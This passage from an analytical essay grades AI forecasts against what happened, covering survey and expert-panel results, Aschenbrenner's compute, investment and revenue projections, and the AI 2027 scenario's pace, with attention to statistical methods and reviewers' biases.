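|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The first two forecasts gave more than 50% to the outcome that occurred. The third was too low, mainly because respondents underestimated how much a language model could help a beginner. A model could earn a "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that truly new threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

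This ruling was a matter of judgement. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues said they wouldn't be able to decide the question, because the new framework tracked these threats differently. The organisers later ruled "Yes". The median forecasts on the three decided questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without this question, they score a respectable 0.14. OpenAI rates its own models, so these questions tested how well people could predict both the danger and the company's judgement of it.

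The volunteers overestimated public concern about AI. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and counts AI under advances in computers and technology. About 0.45% of answers fell into this category in 2024. The volunteers' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.625%. A share of 2% would have put technology level with crime or education in the April 2025 poll.

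A few respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. Epoch AI suspects that most people picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The error is better evidence about priorities than about worry, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still tell a pollster that prices or immigration matter more.

### How often the ranges contained the result

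Respondents could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, though only 35% to 39% of them gave a usable one.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

The average is 77%, close to the ideal. The separate rows are harder to interpret because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. Each row's share therefore depends on how surprising that result was, as well as on how careful the forecasters were. The OSWorld share may also be based on the earlier result of 66.3%.

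Revenue still stands out, because more than two-fifths of the ranges missed the result. Most of those that missed were presumably too low, given how low the median was.

### Early and late dates for HLMI

People who expected HLMI before 2030 generally made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, for example on FrontierMath, but they weren't more accurate. Epoch AI compared the two groups' scores on the five benchmarks, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. People with dates up to 2030 averaged −0.014, and people with later dates averaged +0.059. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

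One likely reason is that high forecasts were more accurate than low ones on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

A forecaster can also expect high benchmark scores but a late date for HLMI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of about 2031. They disagree partly about how much high benchmark scores indicate progress toward HLMI, so they could forecast the same scores for next year and still give very different dates for HLMI.

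Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks do little to support a forecaster's HLMI date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later HLMI dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so someone's HLMI date is a poor guide to how well they will forecast benchmarks.

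We can't learn much about real sceptics from this comparison, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040 and most of the "late" group had dates in the 2030s. The test also covers only one year and five benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in skill.

Ajeya Cotra came third on the leaderboard. The rankings also show that answering late helped. Daniel Kokotajlo was 41st out of 413 but eighth among the 138 people who forecast before o3 was announced, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had been able to take o3 into account. Two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who both answered after the announcement, came 10th and 16th. The project's staff are included here only if they chose to share their names. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of the rulings and the scoring method.

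### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey was open to anyone, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose most of the participants in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

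The fourth set, in November and December 2025, included LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

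A reader objected in the comments that this was 5 problems out of 15. When the institute asked the question, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

The objection is good, because scores on 15 problems are very noisy. A 95% confidence interval for a model that solves 5 of them runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and a model with a true success rate of 2 in 15 would solve 5 or more about 4% of the time. The record is also the best result from many models, which makes a lucky score more likely, but the experts were forecasting the record and should have allowed for that. Their forecast was clearly too low, though the score is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it looks.

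In the eighth set, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. METR's record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

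The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for 8-hour tasks at 80% success. If both their medians were right, the time horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take at least three more years to more than double again. The superforecasters gave 2028, which fits their 2026 forecast better.

In the ninth set, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because the models were already out. This fits some panellists' argument that governments usually regulate how people use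 a model, not its release. The question remains unresolved, but this was another close call, since the suspension resembled what the forecasters who expected an early date had in mind.

The panel also forecast when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this has probably happened. The superforecasters last took the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's account of the panel's forecast, objecting that its summary made the superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI than its full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the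 dispute.

These are individual comparisons, and the institute picked some of them because they were striking. Scores on all the questions that have come due would be much better evidence of the panel's accuracy.

A fixed panel can already show whether people are changing their minds, because it surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas a shift on Metaculus might only mean that new people had joined. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated the impact they expected from AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 11% of participants lowered their rating by more than a point.

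### Is a share of votes a probability?

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics raised two objections in November 2025.

The first was that the slow scenario isn't very slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress than this had no slower scenario to choose. One of the institute's researchers replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered everything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Because panellists disagreed that much about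 the present, they may have meant very different things by the same answer.

The second objection was more serious. Panellists hadn't given a probability for each scenario. They had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose it at the end of 2030. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 25% chance of dramatic progress, after which 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 75% chance of something less, after which 4% would. The share she expects on average is

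$$0.25\times 0.80+0.75\times 0.04=0.23$$

A second expert is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still choose "rapid". Both experts answer 23%, but only the first thinks a majority might choose "rapid", and she gives that a 25% chance. If she reports the most likely share instead of the average, she will answer 4%.

The average share would equal a probability if the whole panel were certain to agree in 2030, but agreement isn't guaranteed. The institute asked the question this way because it can score a vote even when no objective measure of overall progress exists. By early December it had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

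A later question avoids the problem because its answer is a real probability. In spring 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The outcome again depends on a vote.

Some newer forecasts are still hard to score because they depend on scenarios for AI progress through 2030. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the 2026 figure long before anyone knows which forecast to compare it with.

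### The 2026 survey so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, AI R&D uplift and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, and the correct answers to most questions depend on where things stand on 31 December.

In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put about 70% on less than 4.5 months and only 5% on more than 7 months. The LEAP experts were far more cautious a month or two later, forecasting a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which means doubling about every 7 months. The two questions don't match exactly, since LEAP asked about the highest horizon and Manifold about a trend through several models.

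Cotra published her own forecasts on 14 January 2026. Her median forecast was that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from just under 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every 5 months. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Cotra checked ten other predictions on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given an 80% chance that AI wouldn't be able to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after several months of play and about 112,000 steps. A month later, Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, and she thinks this already proves her wrong. A single miss at 80% matters less than her retreat from her software engineering forecast.

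## Aschenbrenner's compute-based forecasts against the record

Unlike tournament and survey participants, who answered other people's questions, Aschenbrenner (2024) chose his own subjects in *Situational Awareness*. He made dated forecasts of how big the largest computer clusters would be in 2026, how much the world would spend on AI, and when a technology company would earn $100 billion a year from it. Some of those dates have passed, and several reviewers have graded the essay.

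### What the essay forecasts

The essay attributes AI progress to growing training computation, more efficient algorithms and unhobbling. It puts the growth of the first two at half an order of magnitude a year each. The rate for computation comes from Epoch AI's records of the past decade and a half. The rate for algorithms comes mainly from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar but less certain trend for language models.

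Aschenbrenner says that the gains from unhobbling are at least roughly as large as those from computation or algorithms, each of which he puts at about half an OOM a year, but he gives no annual rate for unhobbling itself. His best evidence is a set of tests by METR on a single base model, GPT-4. The model completed 5% of METR's tasks in its raw state, 20% with the further training it had on release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software.

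The two rates he does give add up to one OOM a year. At that rate, the nearly five years from March 2023 to the end of 2027 would bring almost five OOMs, which fits his best guess of five. His range is three to six.

These are the main dated claims:

| Subject | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | About 1 million H100-equivalent chips, 1 gigawatt | About 2026 |
| World investment in AI | About $500 billion a year | About 2026 |
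| AI revenue of one big technology company | $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 5% | About 2026 |
| Open models | Much further behind the closed ones | Next couple of years |
| Doing the work of an AI researcher | "Strikingly plausible" | By 2027 |

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when the essay came out. Open models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

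Aschenbrenner admits that progress could stall if developers run out of training data, and that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. His phrase "strikingly plausible" doesn't give a probability, and people who put the chance at 20% or 70% could both use it.

### Training computation

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Growth of half an OOM a year from its release in March 2023 gives, for September 2025,

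$$2.1\times10^{25}\times10^{0.5\times2.5}\approx3.7\times10^{26}$$

Epoch AI's largest published estimate by then was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. That is a third above the line, or about three months ahead of schedule.

The result depends on the line's start date. The essay's appendix counts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which raises the September 2025 figure to about 7 × 10²⁶ and puts Grok 4 about four months behind schedule. Either way, the forecast was good, since an error of a few months is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

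The forecast was less accurate for companies other than xAI. In June 2025, a year after the essay, Nathan Delisle published an audit that compared several models with the line from March 2023. xAI's earlier model, Grok 3, was about 0.4 OOMs above the line, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 57% of the line, on an estimate that Delisle calls speculative. Meta's largest Llama 4 model, which was still in training, had used less than a fifth of the computation the line implied.

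Delisle suggests that the Llama figure could be two to six times too low, because the standard formula leaves out some of the work of training. If so, other models' estimates that use the same formula need the same correction, perhaps including the one for GPT-4 at the start of the line, and raising only Llama's makes the forecast look better than it should.

So the line describes the company that used the most computation, and most leading developers fell below it. Aschenbrenner forecasts the computation behind "frontier AI systems" but doesn't specify whether he means the largest system or a typical one.

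For October 2026, the line gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations if it starts in March 2023 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ if it starts in August 2022. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the year's leading models reached these levels, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such figures. In mid-2025, Epoch AI already listed the training computation of OpenAI's reasoning models as impossible to estimate. According to *Retrospective Book Review*, Epoch AI expected growth in training computation to resume with GPT-6. Bigger data centres don't show whether models reached these levels, because companies can also use them to serve customers or run experiments.

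### Algorithmic efficiency

The evidence on algorithms is weaker. Delisle looked for published improvements since GPT-4 and multiplied their effects together:

- better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training: 1.5 times
- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word: 2 times
- better training data: 1.2 times

Delisle's figures give a product of about 3.5, or 10 at their most generous. Over "the 15 months since GPT-4", he calculates, that is between 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a range that includes the essay's figure of 0.5.

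But GPT-4 had been out for 27 months by then. Over that period, the same multipliers give between 0.24 and 0.44 OOMs a year, so even the higher figure is below Aschenbrenner's rate.

Some of the methods are also older than GPT-4. One of the mixture-of-experts papers dates from 2021, so OpenAI could have used the idea in GPT-4. A reader added that many new optimisers are said to offer large savings, but few are ever used in a big training run.

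These objections all lower the estimate, but accounting for secrecy would probably raise it. The leading companies have stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so a list of public methods must miss some of the best ones. We can't tell from the audit whether the true rate was 0.25 or 0.75 OOMs a year, a difference of 2.5 OOMs over five years.

### Clusters, investment and power

Delisle found that the largest training clusters were behind the forecast in Aschenbrenner's essay. The essay's figures imply about 300,000 H100s and 0.3 gigawatts by mid-2025. The largest publicly known clusters had around 100,000 and drew roughly half the forecast power, which put them about a year behind on chips. A reader noted that Meta had used only 32,000 of its chips to train Llama 4.

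The gap in power has since closed. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the forecast of 1 gigawatt. However, the forecast was about single training clusters, and a data centre of that size needn't use all its chips for one model.

Investment has matched or exceeded the forecast. The essay estimates $150 billion for 2024 and expects the total to double each year, which gives $300 billion for 2025. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts the AI infrastructure market that year at $337 billion. The two quantities aren't quite the same, because S&P Global measures suppliers' revenue and Aschenbrenner includes everything that goes into a data centre.

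Aschenbrenner's forecasts can also be checked against capital spending by the four largest buyers. He expected Microsoft and Google to spend at least $50 billion each in 2024, and Amazon's cloud business and Meta at least $40 billion each, for a total of at least $180 billion. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion in the four companies' plans for 2026. That is about four times his 2024 figure, which matches the growth rate he forecast for those two years, though some of the money goes to things other than AI.

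Delisle judged that AI's share of US electricity was close to the 3% that the essay implies for 2025. But he counted capacity that companies had contracted for as well as power they already used, and some of that capacity wasn't due until 2027. His estimate therefore includes electricity that companies expected to need but had not yet used.

The audit's figure for chips has the opposite problem. The essay implies that AI should have used around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2025. Delisle calculates 6% to 7% but still records the checkpoint as met. His figure for AI was 688,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, which is 14% of the 4.8 million wafers a year that Aschenbrenner assumed as capacity. The forecast may well have been right, but Delisle's 6% to 7% doesn't support his verdict.

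Aschenbrenner also predicted that electricity would be the main obstacle to expansion in the US. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that makers of large gas turbines had sold their output through 2027 and that some buyers faced a six-year wait. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's essay identified the electricity obstacle about six months before the industry agreed. In 2025 fast memory chips were in the shortest supply, and the essay had also named them as a near-term constraint.

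### Whose $100 billion?

The revenue forecast starts with OpenAI. Press reports put its annualised revenue at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, and Aschenbrenner extends this doubling every six months. By June 2026, 28 months after the second report, the line reaches

$$\$2\text{ billion}\times2^{28/6}\approx\$51\text{ billion}$$

This is only half of the $100 billion that the essay gives for mid-2026. The line doesn't reach $100 billion until December.

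The difference arises because Aschenbrenner rounds towards earlier dates. He says the trend reaches $10 billion by "late 2024/early 2025", but the exact date is April 2025. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion then takes another 20 months, and he allows about 18 at most.

He also switches from one company's revenue to another's. The $100 billion milestone is for a single "big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)", not for OpenAI or the whole industry, and it counts revenue from AI products and from selling access to the company's models. Another passage in the essay mentions "$100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies", which could mean a combined total, but the chapter that derives the number makes clear that it applies to one company.

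To show that this is realistic, Aschenbrenner points out that Microsoft Office has around 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in $140 billion a year from it.

The line and the milestone need separate verdicts. This table compares the line with the two leading AI developers:

| Date | Trend line | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
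| End of 2025 | $25 billion | $21.4 billion | |
| February–March 2026 | $32 billion or more | $25 billion | About $19 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $60–64 billion | Over $40 billion | Over $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $76 billion | Near $70 billion (unconfirmed) | |

The figures up to March come from *Supersonic Tsunami* (2026), a commentary newsletter. Later figures come from The Business Times and Axios for OpenAI and from Reuters for Anthropic. Reuters relied on one source and Axios on unnamed sources, so the last two rows are less certain than they look.

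OpenAI was about two months behind the line in February and about four months behind in August. If the Axios report is right, it had nearly caught up by the end of September. Anthropic, which was not part of the extrapolation, went slightly above the line in July. This is remarkably accurate for a trend that Aschenbrenner drew through two points.

The revenue forecast for a big technology company was less accurate. Jamie Harris's two-year evaluation of the essay, published in March 2026, put the most generous figure for any company at about $60 billion and called revenue the clearest miss. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with three months to go. At the essay's growth rate, those three months would have raised $60 billion to only about $85 billion, so the forecast was still too high, though by much less than half an order of magnitude.

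OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for the summer of 2026 add up to more than $100 billion, but that total doesn't show that the forecast succeeded, because the essay predicted a different quantity.

### Open models

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind. Until about 2022, companies published their methods, so anyone with enough money could copy the leaders. Once the leaders stopped publishing, he reasoned, each new secret would widen the gap. He thought a few American developers would end up with an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much compute.

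*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, grades this forecast "wrong". It puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind the best closed models and says they cost much less to use. DeepSeek had also made real advances in model design rather than just copying.

A reader of the scorecard disagreed, arguing that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on a lasting advantage for closed ones. The scorecard's author maintained that open models haven't faded, but conceded that the best models are still closed and that a lead of a few months might matter a great deal in a race between countries.

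Part of the dispute is about distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. American companies have accused Chinese developers of this. If the accusations are true, the open models depend on the closed ones and might always arrive later. But the forecast was that secrecy would keep others from catching up, and distillation works even when a company keeps its methods secret.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fall far behind was conditional on American companies protecting their secrets. He predicted that they would fail to, and that the key methods would reach China within 12 to 24 months, so strong Chinese models don't strictly contradict him. But nobody has shown that espionage produced those models, and DeepSeek published its new designs. The forecast therefore seems wrong, though the size of the closed models' lead is still in dispute.

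### The work of an AI researcher

The essay's most specific benchmark forecast was about GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. In mid-2024 the best model scored about 60%, while people with a PhD in the subject scored roughly 80%. Aschenbrenner expected models to master it in "the next generation or two". Dubach reports that GPT-5 later scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%. The forecast was right, though Aschenbrenner had also written that every benchmark of the day would be saturated by 2027 and that this wasn't saying much.

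The essay's claim that AI will be able to fully do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027 is still open. In June 2026 the two-year scorecard found AI systems strong at programming but found no demonstration that they could carry out research alone from beginning to end. In September OpenAI said it had a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Both companies were assessing their own systems, and neither described one that could fully do a researcher's job.

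### How the reviewers graded

Harris had language models do most of his evaluation. Claude picked out the essay's main claims and checked them against what it found on the web, then Gemini criticised the result in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and decided on the framing. He softened the wording on revenue in response to one reader's comment, and added a section on China after a reader pointed out that its rivalry with the US was central to the essay.

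The two-year scorecard rates three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Its author says that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text and that Claude did much of the research. He also runs the website where the grades are updated, so he benefits from attention to them. At least one figure in the post is doubtful. The post gives 2040 as the forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the survey's combined forecast was 2047.

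The scorecard's most useful feature is its list, published in advance, of conditions for changing each grade. The conditions for computation are very lenient. That grade becomes "wrong" only if the next generation of models falls more than one order of magnitude below the trend, or if a major developer publicly gives up on scaling. One order of magnitude is two years of growth at the essay's rate, so a company could train in 2027 with the computation that the trend gives for 2025 and still count as on track.

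The reviews are also not three separate confirmations. The scorecard relies on Delisle's audit for its evidence that computation and algorithms are on track, but the audit was already a year old when the scorecard used it and has the problem with months described above. The scorecard's revenue figures come partly from Harris.

Dubach, who considered evidence up to 21 May 2026, concluded more broadly that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up, while most of what it expected of governments hadn't happened. No government had taken over the leading developers, democracies had not formed a grand coalition, and the US had loosened its export controls on chips instead of tightening them. Some of these forecasts have deadlines as late as 2028.

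Dubach's list of successes is a little generous. It includes AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips, which Aschenbrenner only quoted. It also includes the construction of huge data centres in the Gulf states, but Aschenbrenner had warned against building them there, which is only loosely a forecast. Still, the pattern Dubach describes is believable, because spending and electricity use have momentum that a forecaster can extrapolate, whereas a new president can reverse a policy in a week.

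### Did counting compute earn the credit?

The essay's reasoning needs its forecasts of computation to be accurate and computation to have caused the gains in ability. Accurate forecasts don't establish that causal link, but it looks sound for the early part of the period, because Steinhardt attributed about 11 of the 18 points that models gained on MATH between 2022 and 2023 to larger models and more data.

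The link is much weaker after that. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning. *Retrospective Book Review* describes it as underwhelming, but describes o3, which reasons at length before it answers, as a leap at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August, was much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, science and programming, although Epoch AI estimated that it had probably taken less computation to train.

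Better algorithms could in principle explain this, since effective compute counts them too. Suppose GPT-5 took half as much computation as GPT-4.5 (an invented figure, because the real ones are secret). At the essay's rate, six months of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 1.8. GPT-5's effective compute would then be 0.5 × 1.8, or 90% of GPT-4.5's, and the two models should have been about equally good.

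The forecast is only informative if the rate of algorithmic progress, half an OOM a year, is fixed beforehand, and at that rate most of GPT-5's advantage must have come from somewhere else. Arguing that algorithms must have improved faster than usual in those six months would be circular, because researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from performance. If any unexpected improvement in performance counts as a gain in efficiency, effective compute will always appear to explain performance.

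Reasoning methods are the obvious candidate. Delisle cites an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. The model's score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change to its original training.

Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he forecast reasoning models. He wrote that models of the time could use only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) to think coherently about a problem. He guessed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which makes this equivalent to a few minutes of thought. A few hundred thousand tokens would be equivalent to a working week, and millions to several months. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes, which would let them think for that long. OpenAI launched o1, its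 first reasoning model, within months of the essay. Dubach credits him with predicting a kind of model that didn't exist yet.

He deserves that credit, though it isn't clear how much is due to his method. The essay's trend lines don't imply that reasoning would work, or when. Aschenbrenner knew what researchers were trying. He cites published work on models that think before they answer, and he had worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis, two months before the essay came out. He describes his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Dubach doubts that insiders already agreed on the importance of reasoning. Even if they didn't, the prediction came from good judgement about a research direction, which someone could have made without counting OOMs.

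Computation still mattered. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of it, as does a model that writes a hundred thousand tokens before it answers, and companies need it to find out which methods work. A forecaster who expected total computing power to grow quickly was therefore right to expect progress. But the essay's main chart leaves out unhobbling and tracks the training of base models, where progress was disappointing.

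The more serious objection is that unhobbling makes the theory impossible to falsify. Continued improvement in larger base models counts as support for scaling, and if they disappoint but reasoning succeeds, that counts as support for unhobbling. If both disappoint, Aschenbrenner can point to his warning that data might run out. Because unhobbling has no specified rate, it can account for any gap between the predicted ability and what effective compute explains.

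Delisle's attempt to supply a rate shows how hard this is. He gets 0.56 OOMs a year, very close to the 0.5 he takes the essay to have forecast, using a method he describes as heuristic. It treats the ratio between two test scores as a multiple of compute, so DeepSeek's rise from 15.6% to 71.0% counts as a 4.5-fold gain. By the same logic, a rise from 1% to 50% would count as a 50-fold gain, but a rise from 50% to 100% would count as only a twofold gain.

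Aschenbrenner's theory could still prove wrong. If effective compute has grown by five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 but no AI system can do a researcher's job, his comparison with preschoolers and high-schoolers will have been misleading. If such a system arrives by then after much less growth, he will have been right about the date but wrong about how much compute was needed.

Researchers could run a sharper test using the exchange rate between thinking and training that Aschenbrenner borrowed from research on the board game Hex. They could let a base model reason at length, then estimate how much larger a model without reasoning would have to be to match its score. If that ratio is about the same across many models and tests, forecasters can measure unhobbling in OOMs of training and extrapolate it. If no model without reasoning matches the score at any size, reasoning can't be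 converted into OOMs of training.

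## AI 2027's forecasts against the record

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that predicted AI progress year by year up to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out", he said on a web forum when he introduced the sequel, *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the 2021 post's date could mistake it for a slightly muddled history of the years since. Alexander helped write the sequel, so he had a reason to praise the original.

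The 2021 post seems weak on propaganda. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Someone on the *AI 2027* side replied that the scenario had hardly any propaganda before mid-2026, and that the 2021 post was the place to look for it.

### How the authors arrived at 2027

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April 2025. By then Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

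AI 2027's authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Writing a story one step at a time tends to produce early dates. Suppose four steps must happen in turn, and each most likely takes six months but could take far longer, so that the average is a year. If a writer always picks the most likely length, the steps take two years in the story, although they would take four years on average. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

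AI 2027's dates depend on more than growth in computing power. Aschenbrenner predicted AI abilities from effective compute, whereas Kokotajlo's team extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder". From then on, the scenario's pace depends on AI R&D uplift, because each system helps to build the next. The key dates could therefore be wrong even if the compute forecasts were exactly right. The team has since written that most of its uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of compute will produce.

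AI 2027's forecasters also disagreed about when a superhuman coder would arrive. The scenario puts this in March 2027, but their own model gave December 2028, and Eli Lifland's personal median was 2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the supplement on these dates, expected it to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

### How the authors measure pace

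The AI Futures Project grades the scenario by comparing its speed with the speed of real events. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion two months later, in June. In reality, this took six months, until October, which gives a pace of two divided by six, or about 0.33.

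The authors then use the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates, counting from publication in April 2025, or 2025.25:

$$\text{adjusted date}=2025.25+\frac{\text{scenario date}-2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that date moves to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65, or about 2027.9, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and after including this they got mid-2028 and mid-2030.

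The formula assumes a constant pace, which is strange for a scenario whose main claim is that progress will accelerate. If AI soon starts to speed up AI research, a slow first year would not necessarily delay later events in proportion.

### Why the choice of average matters

The first grading, dated 12 February 2026, covered events up to the end of 2025. Its headline result was that progress had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. This figure came from averaging the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then averaging the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

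Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where the scenario did well. If those seven had averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged only 0.53, given the overall mean of 0.75. A plain average of individual predictions therefore gives a lot of weight to forecasts about data centres. In the formula above, a pace of 84% puts automated coding in about April 2027, seven months earlier than a pace of 65%.

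The authors preferred the category average because they can track abilities directly and don't consider compute central. Their choice is reasonable, and it gave them a worse grade than the alternatives. But the average covers only a handful of categories, so the very low result for uplift could pull it down a long way.

Events in 2025 moved at 65% of the pace in AI 2027's scenario, so the scenario was too aggressive. But they moved faster than both the model and Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had forecast. Lifland's median of 2030 for a superhuman coder implied a pace of about 40%, and the model's date of December 2028 implied about 50%.

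### The results by kind

| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
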